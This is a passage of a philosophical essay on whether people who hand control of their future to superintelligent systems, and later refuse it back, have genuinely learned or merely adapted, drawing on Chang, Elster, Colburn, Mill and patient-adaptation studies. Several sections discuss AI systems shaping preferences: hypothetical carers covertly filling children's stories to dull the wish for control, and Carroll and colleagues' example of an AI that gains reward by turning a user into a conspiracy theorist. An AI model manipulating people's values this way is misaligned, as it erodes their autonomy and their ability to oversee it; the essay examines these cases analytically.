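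Choice-based transformation requires that a person's existing reasons fail to settle the choice. Chang thinks this happens when two options are "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good either. Suppose a woman finds that having a child would be neither better nor worse for her than remaining childless. If the two options were equally good, the offer of a part-time nanny would make having a child the better one. It may well not, in which case the options are on a par. The served and authored futures could also be on a par. A small improvement to the served one, such as slightly better dental care, would probably not settle the choice for someone torn between them.

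Chang says that when options are on a par, a person can commit herself to one of them. She puts her will behind a feature of it, such as the bond between parent and child, and so creates a new reason to choose it. Chang calls it drifting if she has a child only because her friends are having them, and plumping if she picks an option for no reason. She may still be transformed in these cases, but the transformation happens to her.

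On this account, humanity could commit itself to authorship without having discovered that authorship is better, and served people could likewise commit themselves to being served. They debated the offer for years, so their refusal could be a decision to stand behind their way of life rather than drift. Such a decision would give them a new reason to continue, and outsiders might have to respect it. But it would not be evidence that the served life was better all along, and it would give present-day people, who have made no such commitment, no reason to choose that life.

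One objection is that commitments not based on any standard are arbitrary, so people could use them to justify anything they liked. Chang replies that commitments create reasons only when the other reasons don't settle the choice. If motherhood would make a woman suicidal, she cannot give herself sufficient reason to have a child by committing to it. Similarly, people could not justify human government by committing to it if they knew it would lead to famine.

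This answer limits what people can commit to, but someone still has to show that the two futures are on a par. Many defenders of authorship think an authored life is clearly better, and many served people would say the same of their own lives. People can also easily mistake ignorance for parity. Someone who knows too little about one of the lives may feel torn much like someone who knows both and finds neither better, but she needs to learn more before she commits herself.

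Carlsmith admits that he has no full account of how a choice can be neither an attempt to meet a standard nor arbitrary. He points out that such choices differ from picking between two identical things, because people care which option they choose. This is true of authorship, but caring about a choice does not show that one has chosen well.

Another difficulty is that Chang's account concerns one person's will. A majority vote might commit the people who voted for it, but it is less clear how it could commit the minority, let alone people not yet born. Chang discusses Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman, a socialist who expects to become rich and conservative. To make sure his older self gives his wealth to the peasants, he makes a contract that only his wife can revoke, and asks her never to revoke it. People today could try something similar by making human government impossible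 to abolish. But their descendants would then govern themselves because their ancestors had left them no alternative. If the ancestors did leave them one, some later generation might take it.

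## Whether the origin of a preference decides its authority

If people today made human government impossible to abolish, their descendants would probably grow fond of it, partly because they had no alternative. A critic could discount that fondness for the same reason that defenders of the adaptation reading discount the contentment of people served by superintelligence. On the transformation reading, what people have learned matters more than how they came to live as they do.

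An example in Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* shows why both views are tempting. Amy's parents forced her to practise tennis relentlessly as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her talent. She is now free of them and loves the game. Forbidding her to play would harm her, so her preference has some authority despite its origin. But nobody would cite her love of tennis as evidence that her parents had treated her well. Similarly, we might owe it to people served by superintelligence to respect their refusal of control, while doubting that their refusal shows the handover was good.

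### Telling adaptation from learning

Elster used a reversibility test to distinguish adapted preferences from learned ones. An adapted preference should switch back when the lost option returns, but a preference learned by trying both options should not. Suppose a man who has always preferred village life moves to a city, and after two years he prefers the city. Then he moves back. If he soon prefers the village again, his preference is simply adapting to where he lives. If he keeps missing the city, he has probably learned something by trying both, because he still has that knowledge after moving back.

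Breakey explains why some preferences switch back so quickly. Someone who can't have something, such as a lover or a promotion, may work up scorn for it and habitually dwell on its defects, while her original desire survives underneath. If it becomes available, she drops the scorn and admits she always wanted it. Breakey distinguishes this from "Hellenistic Adaptation", named after the Stoics and Epicureans, in which a person stops wanting what she can't get because wanting it made her unhappy. She has no hidden desire left, so a new offer may leave her unmoved even though she has learned nothing about the thing she once wanted.

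The served people's refusal is therefore good evidence that they are not hiding a frustrated wish to govern. It is much weaker evidence that they have learned anything about governing, since people who had lost the wish, or never formed it, would also refuse. A better test would be to have human assemblies govern for thirty years before the systems took over again.

If people came to prefer governing and still preferred it once the systems were back in charge, they would seem to have learned something in favour of authorship. If they simply preferred whichever arrangement they were living under, we could learn little from either preference. But if they understood the work, did it reasonably well and still wanted the systems back throughout the thirty years, that would support the transformation reading far better than a single vote can.

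Lost skill could spoil this test, because people whose families had not governed for six generations would probably govern badly at first. If they came to dislike self-government, they might be reacting more to the shortages and muddle than to self-government itself. Similarly, someone who gives up the violin after a month knows only what it is like to play badly. A fairer test would begin with small decisions and give people time to improve before they judged self-government.

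Habit could also make the test unreliable, because a preference can persist without being learned. A smoker who has gone a year without cigarettes knows life with and without them, and may still want to smoke. Switching back doesn't always mean that someone has merely adapted, either. The man in the village may prefer living there again because his mother is ill there. People served by a superintelligence might want to govern during a crisis and be served in calmer times, with no change in what they value.

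### Influences that depend on concealment

The reversibility test requires waiting to see what people do, whereas Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, looks at how the preference formed. He agrees with Elster that adaptation undermines autonomy but thinks Elster does not properly explain why. Colburn argues that adaptation involves covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains her preference, and so has not decided on it for herself.

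The word "necessarily" matters because many influences that go unnoticed would still work if people noticed them. A man might like a brand of watch because advertisements have linked it in his mind with being loved. If he noticed the link, he would find it ridiculous, and it would probably stop working. But a woman who taught herself to like olives can know exactly why she likes them and go on liking them. Similarly, the layout of a town may make its residents fond of walking without their noticing, and they may be just as fond of it after a planner explains why.

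Colburn uses this idea to separate the fox from people who plan their own characters. But he also cites the philosopher David Zimmerman's worry that Elster cannot distinguish character planning from self-abnegation, in which someone deliberately gives up desires because her options have shrunk dramatically. A prisoner who trains himself not to miss his family, for example, knows what he is doing, but something may still be badly wrong with his situation.

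The researcher Nora Ammann puts more weight on who directs the change. In one of her examples, Daniel sets out to appreciate jazz, much as Callard's man did with opera, and comes to love it. Elsa comes to love jazz after joining a cult that venerates it and changes its members' tastes with drugs and psychological pressure. Both end up loving the same music, so the music can't be what makes Elsa's change objectionable. Ammann suggests that Daniel's change is legitimate because he directed it himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Finley, who becomes obsessed with jazz because a recommendation system keeps suggesting videos about it, falls between the two.

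Ammann offers this criterion as a starting point. If legitimate change always required a way to stop, we would have to reject some changes that almost everyone would welcome, both before and after. For example, a patient may have good reason to choose an operation that no surgeon can safely stop halfway. Ammann accepts that her criterion would count even against pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people had some way to back out, but she thinks giving up the criterion would risk much worse outcomes.

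### Three kinds of carer

In the first hypothetical case, the systems caring for people shape them deliberately. The systems notice that people worry less if they do not want control, so they fill children's stories with tedious assemblies and never volunteer the reason. If adults who found out would feel manipulated and start to care about control again, the influence was covert in Colburn's sense. It also fails Ammann's condition, because people could not stop an influence they did not know about.

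People might have asked for such treatment, however. Colburn notes that someone who fails to change herself openly could ask an expert to change her by covert methods. She would not see how the methods worked, but she would have made the crucial decision herself. The generation that gave up control could have made this request, but only for itself.

A carer that changes people only as a side effect is closer to the one in the original story, where the systems decide well and people with little to worry about lose interest in deciding. Colburn's test is whether people's indifference would survive their learning its cause, and it applies even when nobody intended the change, since nobody manipulated the fox either. Served people may know that they care little about control partly because they never had it, and remain indifferent. If so, the influence is not covert. By Ammann's standard the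 case is mixed, like Finley's. People could have refused any one delegation, but stopping the whole process would have been expensive for any firm or country that tried it alone.

The third carer explains everything it does, so people face no covert influence. Colburn leaves open whether that is enough to make a preference independent. A surgeon might describe every cut to a patient who was strapped to the table. The carer would also have to choose what to mention first and how to phrase it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even though the probabilities are identical. A superintelligent carer could probably predict which true explanation people would find easiest to accept.

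Ammann's condition also comes close to assuming that authorship is valuable. A whole species can stop or redirect a change in its values only if it has considerable control over its future. The served people lose that control once their refusal is final, so later changes in their values will fail the condition almost automatically. A defender of the served life could fairly object that this settles the dispute by definition.

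The condition is easier to defend as a rule about evidence. If people could have stopped a change at many points but let it continue, they had many chances to show that they disliked it. Those chances become less informative if the change gradually removes people's wish to use them. For example, if people could stop a change at any time over a century but lost all interest in doing so during the first decade, only about the first ten years of their choices are useful evidence.

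### An AI that can change how people judge it

Engineers usually train an AI system to maximise a single reward function, a rule that scores what the system does. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when that rule depends on a person who can change. Their model tracks the world and the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each action by the AI can alter both. Each state of mind has its own reward function, so the same person might score the same action very differently at different times.

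In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob hates the idea at first and scores the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so he scores every later one at +100. Suppose that leaving him alone scores 0 and that the AI adds up the score Bob gives at each step. Over *H* steps, showing him conspiracy theories every time earns

−100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100(*H* − 2).

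This is zero for two steps and positive for three or more, so an AI that plans at least three steps ahead will convert Bob. Carroll and colleagues call the situation "normatively ambiguous" because no course of action is best under both of his reward functions. Before the change, Bob would want the AI never to show him such material, even if he became a believer, and afterwards he would want it always to show it, even if he stopped believing.

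They also prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person can change only once and can't change back. If her long-run average score after the change would be higher than the best average she could get without it, an AI that scores each moment in this way and plans far enough ahead will cause the change. For a long-lived civilisation this has much the same effect as Pettigrew's rule, because slightly higher scores from everyone who came later could outweigh even much lower scores from the people who first lost control.

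Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers might give an AI and find a problem with each.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Her earlier objections never count, so the AI has even more freedom to change her |
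| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The AI may lock those preferences in, or satisfy them and leave her miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would probably have had without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on that path, and may still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, as long as the AI leaves their development unchanged | The AI may be able to do little or nothing |
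| Myopic reward | The person's now, with the AI looking only one step ahead | The AI is less capable, and some bad influence pays off at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it may push her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | The AI may act only if none of them rates the result below inaction, so often it can do nothing |

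Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with initial preferences by adapting Parfit's story of Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. An AI encourages him to pursue this ambition, and he becomes a poet but hates it. The AI keeps encouraging him because it still judges his life by what he wanted at the start.

An AI that judged humanity's future by present-day preferences might insist that people go on governing themselves centuries after they had tried it, understood it and sincerely grown tired of it. An AI that judged by the preferences people end up with would see no objection to a life of being served, no matter how it had made them content with that life.

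The most cautious rule, ParetoUD, requires a description of inaction, which Carroll and colleagues admit is difficult to specify. Before the handover, inaction would leave people governing themselves, and anyone who valued that enough could block a change. After a hundred and fifty years of service, inaction might mean that the systems suddenly stopped running hospitals and farms. Almost everyone would prefer continued service to that. Most people would also prefer a careful return to human government, so the rule might allow both and give no reason to choose between them.

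Carroll and colleagues also show that changing the story about Bob without changing the numbers can make the influence seem desirable. Suppose an AI persuades a man to start a painful course of physiotherapy, which he hates beforehand and is grateful for later. He might give the same scores as Bob. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right objective sometimes can't be identified from the formal structure alone. So even if we knew exactly how people rate their lives before and after a change, we might also have to know how the change came about to decide whether to trust the later ratings.

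### Limiting influence instead of choosing a judge

Kanwal and Tran extend this model. They think AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so they propose five constraints on that influence instead of trying to prevent it. Under these constraints, an AI should avoid setting people's immediate wants against their deeper values, change their preferences only within set bounds, and not make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what people want, it should preserve their options. People should also endorse the result when they look back.

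People served by superintelligence seem to satisfy several of these constraints. They have accurate beliefs, their wants fit together reasonably well, and they approve of how their lives have gone. Kanwal and Tran measure that approval by the preferences people have at the end. Approval alone would therefore raise the problem of the vampire's friends, which is why the limit on influence is important.

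To apply that limit, they compare what people want at each moment with what they would have wanted under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. They cap both the difference at any one moment and the sum of the differences over time. A sudden conversion could exceed the first cap, and even a small change could exceed the second if it lasted. If the preferences of people served by superintelligence differed from the baseline by one unit every year for 150 years, the total would reach 150 units of influence. The total would eventually exceed any fixed cap unless their preferences returned to the baseline.

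This would catch a gradual loss of interest in control that is hard to notice in any single small delegation. But it would also catch lasting improvements, so a carer that permanently reduced racial hatred would use up the budget too. Kanwal and Tran accept that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where people's existing preferences are harmful, as with discrimination or addiction, and say that deciding which changes are improvements requires further moral commitments. Someone who thinks authorship matters in itself will treat people's growing indifference as damage, while someone who thinks it only ever mattered as protection may see the indifference as recovery from an old anxiety.

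The last constraint, to preserve options, depends less on this dispute. Like Yudkowsky's advice to keep options open, it is a reason not to make the refusal final, whether or not the indifference of the people being served is good.

### What people's choices leave out

A study of moral judgement suggests that observing people's choices, even for a long time, would not be enough to settle which changes in their preferences are legitimate. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They analysed the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, which were spread over up to two weeks.

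Each session contained 60 choices between patients who differed in up to eight ways, such as the number of children who depended on them, their past violent crimes and the years of life they would gain. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the details in a different order each time. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the trade-offs were harder.

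Changes of this size would not overturn a large majority among served people. If 80 per cent refused control and a tenth of voters on each side then changed their minds, 74 per cent would still refuse. Explaining the changes is a more serious difficulty. Some participants in the study by Keswani and colleagues took fewer features into account in later sessions. They may have been tired, or have worked out what they really cared about. The researchers could not tell which from the answers, and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

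The study spanned only days and had lay people judge imaginary patients, so it can't be used to estimate how much moral views change over a lifetime. But its lesson about explanation seems likely to apply more widely. If served people voted on the offer every ten years for three centuries and always refused, we could rule out a passing mood, but they might be refusing because they understood the alternative or because they had stopped thinking about it. To find out which, we would have to ask what they thought governing involved and which facts would change their minds.

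### Is the wish for authorship an adaptation?

A served person could ask the same questions of us. Nobody has ever had the option of being cared for by something wiser than any human that had no interests opposed to theirs and reliably did the job well. People have had to choose between governing themselves and being governed by other people, who were often cruel or incompetent. So their attachment to authorship also counts as adaptive on Terlazzo's broad definition.

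The stricter accounts fit less well. A present-day person would resemble Elster's fox only if she had wanted perfect care, found that she couldn't have it, and unconsciously decided that it wasn't worth having. Many people value control without ever having longed for a guardian. Some people may have reacted as the fox did, since people have prayed to protective gods and hoped for a wise king for thousands of years, and talk of the dignity of ruling ourselves might partly console those whose prayers went unanswered.

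A reader can test Colburn's idea by supposing she became convinced that she values human control only because nobody more capable has ever been available. If she mainly wants protection from bad rulers, her attachment to human control might fade once she trusted the systems. If she thinks a species should make its own choices even when others would choose better, her attachment might remain. In either case, her preference would not depend on the explanation being hidden from her, so it would not be an adaptation in Colburn's sense. By the same standard, if a person served by superintelligence is indifferent to human control and remains so after learning the history behind that indifference, the indifference is not an adaptation either.

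The reversibility test is harder to apply to present-day people, because no one can offer them competent care and see what happens. In the history a philosopher imagined, people gave up control once they could do so safely, but this is not evidence of what real people would do.

### The reversal test

Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed another check in *The Reversal Test* (2006), this one for status quo bias, the tendency to favour an arrangement just because it already exists. Suppose someone thinks it would be bad to raise average human intelligence. Bostrom and Ord ask whether she also thinks it would be bad to lower it. If she does, she needs to explain why the current level happens to be about the best. If she can't, we have some reason to suspect bias.

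In the case of authorship, the quantity is how much people decide for themselves. Someone who objects to humanity having less control over its future should ask whether she would also object to more. Many defenders of authorship would welcome more. At present nobody really decides how fast the world develops a dangerous technology, because competition between firms and countries sets the pace. These defenders would like people to decide it together. Since they don't think the present level of control is ideal, the test does not count against them.

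Served people may have more to explain. They do not want to take back the large decisions, but they presumably do not want the systems to choose their partners or religion either, so they think the line between human and machine decisions is already in the right place. They could say that choosing a partner is part of what makes the relationship one's own, and that nobody feels this way about deciding how much land should return to forest. This answer is reasonable, but a defender of authorship could ask why a shared future should not be people's own in much the same way.

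Bostrom and Ord have a more demanding version, the double reversal test, for people who think a change in either direction would be bad. Suppose people make a hundred large decisions in a decade. Then a long series of volcanic eruptions forces them to make forty more, about harvests and shelter. To keep their workload at a hundred, they hand forty of their ordinary decisions to superintelligent systems. When the eruptions end, they make only sixty decisions themselves and could take the other forty back.

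By then the systems already make the forty decisions, so a reader who would take them back is not simply defending the existing arrangement. A reader who would leave them with the systems, for a reason other than the trouble of switching, has some reason to think that delegating them would have been good even without the eruptions. Her answer may well depend on which forty decisions they are. She might happily give up railway planning but want to decide which new kinds of minds should exist. In that case she is attached to certain decisions and would not object to being served in many other ways.

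The test cannot show that her preference is free of adaptation, because she imagines both parts of the story with tastes she formed in a world where no machine governed well. Someone can also have a good reason to favour the existing arrangement. Bostrom and Ord accept that the risks and costs of a change may justify rejecting it, and an obvious example is a permanent handover to systems that might later stop caring for people. But this is an argument about safety, and it would no longer apply if people could somehow be sure of the systems.

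### Where the comparison breaks down

The charge of adaptation therefore applies to both groups, but not equally. Present-day people have learned part of their preference from experience. Over the centuries many populations have been ruled by others and have also ruled themselves, and people who won self-government have often fought to keep it. In this they are closer to the man who has lived in both the village and the city than to the fox. But their rulers were humans who wanted land, taxes or glory, so their experience is evidence about superintelligent care only insofar as the systems resemble those rulers.

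The two groups also differ in who shaped them. Governments teach children to be proud of self-government, which is a reason to suspect our own attachment to it. But different governments, churches and families have taught different things, and they have had strong motives to expose one another's mistakes. Served people grow up in a world run by one group of systems. Even if the systems never intend to change anyone's values, they shift nearly everyone's in the same direction, and served people have no separately governed population to compare themselves with. This is a reason to discount their contentment somewhat more than our attachment to control, especially if the systems benefit from their approval.

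Served people are better placed than we are in another respect. They can read thousands of years of honest history about human government, including letters and diaries by people who loved taking part in it and people who were worn out by it. We have only argument and fiction about competent care by superintelligence.

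## Who is able to compare the two lives

The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that when people disagree about which of two lives is better, we should ask those who know both. People who have lived only one of the lives can't gain experience of the other by reading about it.

### Mill's competent judges

Mill proposed this test in the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861). Critics had complained that a moral theory based on pleasure was fit only for pigs, and he answered that some pleasures are better in kind than others. To find out which of two pleasures is better, we ask people who know both and are equally able to enjoy both. If nearly all of them clearly prefer one, and not from a sense of duty, it is the more desirable. If they would keep it even if it brought more discontent, and would not exchange it for any amount of the other, it is higher in quality. When they disagree,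 the majority decides. Mill calls these people "the only competent judges" and thinks nobody can appeal against their verdict. He applies the test to whole ways of living as well as to single pleasures.

Mill was confident that hardly anyone would agree to become an animal in return for all the pleasures an animal can have, and that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if fools were more satisfied. A fool might disagree, but he knows only his own kind of life. Mill considered attributing this reluctance to pride, love of power, or love of liberty and independence, but he preferred to call it a sense of dignity. He also distinguished happiness from contentment, so he could have accepted that people served by superintelligence were perfectly content and still denied that they were as happy as people can be.

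Mill's own example may not pass his test, because Socrates never lived as a contented fool. Mill might reply that Socrates had enjoyed food, sleep and idle company, and so knew a fool's pleasures well enough. But enjoying these things now and then is different from living a life that contains little else. A reader who once spent a fortnight on a cruise, with somebody else planning every day, knows the served life in much the same limited way.

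Mill also asks his judges to leave moral considerations aside, so even a unanimous verdict would not settle whether humanity has a right or a duty to govern itself.

### When a competent judge prefers the lower life

Mill knew that some people who have enjoyed the higher pleasures later abandon them. Sometimes they give in to temptation, as people do when they damage their health for a treat. Others begin with youthful enthusiasm for everything noble and sink into laziness as they age. Mill denied that people in this second group choose the lower pleasures over the higher ones. He thought they had already lost the ability to enjoy the higher ones, since that ability is "a very tender plant" that dies easily if a person's work and company don't exercise it.

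Mill's explanation is plausible for many people. Someone who reads nothing demanding for twenty years may lose the ability to read anything demanding. But if we infer the loss of ability from the choice itself, no choice could count as evidence against Mill. A defender of authorship could dismiss everyone who tried governing and went back to being served, by saying they must have lost their taste for self-government. A defender of the served life could likewise say that people who prefer governing have become too restless to enjoy being looked after.

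Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people have lived both lives, and that 60 of them prefer to be served and 40 prefer authorship. If we disqualify all 60 because of their preference, the remaining 40 unanimously favour authorship. If we instead test people's abilities separately from their preferences, we might find that 30 of the 60 can no longer enjoy governing and 5 of the 40 can no longer enjoy being cared for. The remaining judges would then favour authorship by 35 to 30. If only 20 of the 60 had lost the ability, they would favour the served life by 40 to 35.

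Mill's test therefore requires checking people's abilities before asking which life they prefer. One could watch whether they get absorbed in a difficult public question, follow it from week to week and argue about it over dinner. If someone did all this and still wanted the machines back, their preference would be real evidence against authorship. Such people are easy to imagine. A retired head teacher, for example, may still run a good meeting and be glad she no longer has to. Mill himself only questioned whether anyone equally open to both kinds of pleasure had ever calmly preferred the lower.

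Inability to enjoy something may also mean that the thing is not good for that person. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) contrasts a celibate monk, who sees the value of sexual satisfaction and gives it up, with asexual people, who consider it unimportant and think their lives are flourishing without it. Mill's condition would disqualify an asexual woman from comparing a life with sex and one without, yet she may be right that she is missing nothing. People served by superintelligence resemble her more than the monk, because they don't see themselves as having given up anything valuable. But they might differ from her in how they came to be this way, if engaging with public questions would have made them more interested in those questions.

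### Contentment under dependence

Mill wrote *The Subjection of Women* around the same time but did not publish it until 1869. *Politics and Ethics*, a chapter on his later writings, treats it and *Utilitarianism* as parts of a single theory of conduct. His opponents said that most women accepted their husbands' authority willingly. Mill replied that many women protested, and that the acceptance of the rest proved little. Men wanted affection from women as well as obedience, so girls were taught that a good woman yields to others and lives for them. By the test in *Utilitarianism*, a woman raised this way could report that she was content, but not that she would have liked independence less, because she had never had it.

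Near the end of the book, Mill turns to people who have known both conditions. He asks men to remember how much more alive they felt once they left boyhood and affectionate elders no longer made their decisions for them. He also doubts that citizens of a free country would give up governing themselves to be governed well by someone else.

Adults are probably the closest we have to competent judges of life under wiser guardians. Nearly all of them once lived under the care of people who knew far more than they did, and few would go back. But growing up also gives people the abilities that make independence enjoyable, so adults experienced the two conditions with different minds. Mill's young man also gained control over his own life, which people served by superintelligence already have. They lack a part in directing the species, and almost nobody can remember gaining that.

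### Four groups of witnesses

We could ask four groups to compare the two lives: people alive today, people born into the served life, the generation that lives through the handover, and people who return to self-rule after being served.

Present-day people know only human government, and their distaste for the alternative may have more to do with the change than with the life that follows it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2008) made a similar point in a lecture. Health economists ask members of the public how much they would sacrifice to avoid a condition such as blindness, and he argued that the answers measure fear, since the people answering are not blind. Readers who imagine the served life may likewise be picturing the day the parliaments close rather than ordinary life forty years later.

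People born into the served life know as little about authorship as we do about their life. L. A. Paul's argument that some lives can be known only from the inside applies to both groups, so if it disqualifies us from comparing the two lives, it disqualifies them too. Like Anita, the deaf woman in Marsh's example, they can speak with authority only about the life they have. Expectations can affect even what people report about themselves. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* recounts Sen's figures from India in 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine, when 48.5 per cent of widowers but only 2.5 per cent of widows described their health as ill or indifferent. The widows were more often malnourished, but they had learned to expect less.

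The handover generation would know both lives, but always in the same order. Its members would have taken part in public affairs when young and been served when old, so a preference for being served might be mostly a preference for rest. They would also be comparing good machine government with the last and perhaps worst years of human government, when people were already losing control. And they might have forgotten what it was like to care. Philosophers have suggested that a transformative experience can take away knowledge as well as provide it, including the memory of how things felt before. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) opens with a Stefan Zweig narrator who finds it almost impossible to assess how happy he used to be, though he is sure he was not unhappy.

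People who returned to self-rule would have lived the two lives in the opposite order. They would start without the skills to govern and, Mill would add, perhaps without the ability to enjoy it. If they persisted until they had both, they would be best able to say what authorship is like, but by then they might be somewhat embarrassed by their old contentment.

Neither of these last two groups exists. But people who fall ill move from one condition to another, as the handover generation would, and people who recover move back. Psychologists have asked both the ill and the recovered to compare health with illness.

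### How dialysis patients feel

In 1999, the sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger gave the name "disability paradox" to the fact that many people with serious disabilities report a good quality of life. In a 1978 survey, dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed it would be 0.39. The healthy people might have been mistaken, or the patients might have pretended to be doing better than they were.

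Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, tried to find out which. They recruited 49 people receiving dialysis three times a week for kidney failure, and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random, usually once in every 90 minutes of the day, and recorded their mood just before the beep, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Patients answered 39 times on average and healthy people 43 times. Because they reported their mood in the moment, they had little opportunity to misremember it or compose a favourable summary. Afterwards, everyone estimated their mood over the week and in various imagined situations.

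| Average mood, from −2 to 2 | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Remembered at the end of the week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagined for life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined for a life without kidney disease | 1.16 | Not asked |

The difference in recorded mood was small enough to be due to chance. The study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.23, so the patients may have been slightly less happy, but probably not much. Only 35 per cent of eligible patients agreed to take part, which might have made the sample unusually cheerful, but those who declined reported a similar average mood on a questionnaire. Riis and colleagues could not rule out that the patients meant something less by "pleasant" than healthy people did. Loewenstein and Ubel describe a later check in which people with diabetes or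 emphysema rated 26 other circumstances, from dandruff to quadriplegia, and used the scale much as other people did.

Healthy people who had never been on dialysis thought they would be unhappy on it, but the patients were mostly in a good mood. This large mistake supports the warning about outsiders in the transformation reading.

The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with Mill's view. The patients were 49 years old on average and had spent about three years on dialysis, so most had presumably known many years of better health. But they thought that without kidney disease their mood would average 1.16, well above what healthy people recorded. Having experienced both sickness and health did not make them accurate about health. The handover generation might likewise remember self-government too fondly.

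Outsiders can underestimate how bad a condition is as well as exaggerate it. In *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy* (2005), Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues found that people living with pain rated it as worse than people without it did. The researchers had expected this because pain has no clear outward sign. Losing authorship has no outward sign either, so we can't assume that outsiders exaggerate how bad it would be.

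*In the Literature* (2005), a review in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, separates patients who recover their spirits by learning new skills or finding new activities and goals from those who do so by denying their condition, lowering their expectations or forgetting what full health is like. We have more reason to trust the judgement of the first group. People who turned from politics to music and became good at it would be adapting in the better way, but people born into the served life could also become good at music and have no idea what they lacked.

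### Content, and still willing to pay for a cure

Mood is only part of what patients care about. Loewenstein, Ubel and their colleagues asked people with a colostomy, a surgical opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag, to imagine that they had ten years to live. They then asked how much of that time the patients would give up to spend the rest with normal bowel function. The median answer was 18 months, or 15 per cent of the time they had left, although their moods were similar to those of people without colostomies. An earlier study found that many dialysis patients would give up more than half their remaining years for healthy kidneys.

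One explanation is that the patients are making a mistake. If they believe, as the dialysis patients did, that good health would make them much happier, they may be offering months of life for an improvement in mood that would not last. Loewenstein and Ubel prefer another explanation, that people care about things that hardly affect their mood. A person may want to be able to do more, even if she never does it, or want her life to have meaning or form a certain kind of story. A wine connoisseur may enjoy the average glass less than a beginner does but still want to keep her palate.

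The evidence is mixed on which explanation is right. In one experiment, the same research group asked people to think about how their feelings about past events had faded, an exercise that had raised estimates of the quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg in an earlier study. This time, the exercise did not significantly change how many years of life people would give up, or how much risk they would accept, to avoid a disability. This suggests that their choices did not depend on expecting to be miserable. However, *Sick but satisfied* reports that when researchers described people in poor health as highly satisfied, respondents became more willing to choose a longer life in poor health over a shorter healthy one.

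The distinction matters for anyone in the handover generation who is cheerful but wants control back. If she expects self-government to make her happier, records of people's moods might show that she is wrong. But if she wants humanity to be able to decide more, or wants its history to be its own work, her good mood is no evidence that she is wrong. Reports that people were happy in the first decades after a handover would therefore tell us little about whether they had stopped wanting authorship.

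Later generations turned down control, but that does not necessarily show that they had no wish for it. These served people appear to feel fine and want nothing more, unlike the patients, who felt fine and still wanted a cure. Yet a colostomy patient at the median would give up at most a year and a half of life for a cure, so she would refuse one that took two years, even though she still wanted to be cured. Served people might similarly value authorship, but not enough to accept worse decisions about disease or dangerous technology.

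The systems offered to stay on as advisers, which should have made control much less demanding. Refusing control even on those terms suggests that the wish for it was weak. Someone could measure that wish by asking served people how much comfort or safety they would give up for authorship, and which decisions they would give up the most to make themselves. If nearly everyone said they would give up nothing, that would support the transformation reading better than a vote can.

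### What former patients remember

In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues surveyed 195 colostomy patients by post, including 100 who had since had normal bowel function restored. These former patients valued life with a colostomy less highly than the current patients did, though the two groups should agree if a colostomy is as tolerable as current patients report.

Both groups know life with a colostomy and life without one, so both seem to be competent judges, yet they disagree. Enoch (2020), in *‘No, actually your life is going considerably worse’*, asks whose answers we should treat as authoritative. The philosopher Nir Eyal sides largely with the people who recovered. In *Measuring Health-State Utility via Cured Patients* (2020), he proposes to correct current patients' ratings by comparing them with former patients' ratings of the same condition. Suppose, with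 invented figures, that current patients rate a condition at 0.85 and former patients rate it at 0.68. The first figure is 1.25 times the second, so if patients with a similar but incurable condition rated theirs at 0.90, we would divide by 1.25 to get a corrected rating of 0.72.

Menzel (2020), in *Bias adjustment and the nature of health-state utility*, doubts that former patients deserve this much trust. Someone who has just escaped a condition feels relieved and may forget how well she had coped with it. She is also invested in the decision to be treated and wants it to have been a good one. Choosing her view over the current patient's assumes that a later judgement is better than an earlier one, which is not obvious here. Mosquera (2021), in *The bias of adapted patients in practice*, adds that Eyal's formula has counterintuitive results.

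Some direct evidence suggests that patients misremember their earlier well-being. Peeters and Smith followed 55 people with new colostomies for seven months and asked them to predict and recall their well-being. The patients tended to think it had improved, partly because they underestimated how well they had been doing before. They also expected more improvement than they got. If people who returned to self-rule misremembered in the same way, they would think governing had improved their lives even if it had changed very little. The handover generation could make the opposite mistake and believe that being served had improved their lives, because they remembered their earlier lives as worse than they were.

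Perhaps neither healthy people nor patients are mistaken. *It must be awful for them* suggests that people judge a condition by comparison with their current one, so the two groups may be judging the same difference from opposite sides. Each would then be right about how the other's life looks from their own, and we would have no neutral position from which to choose between their accounts.

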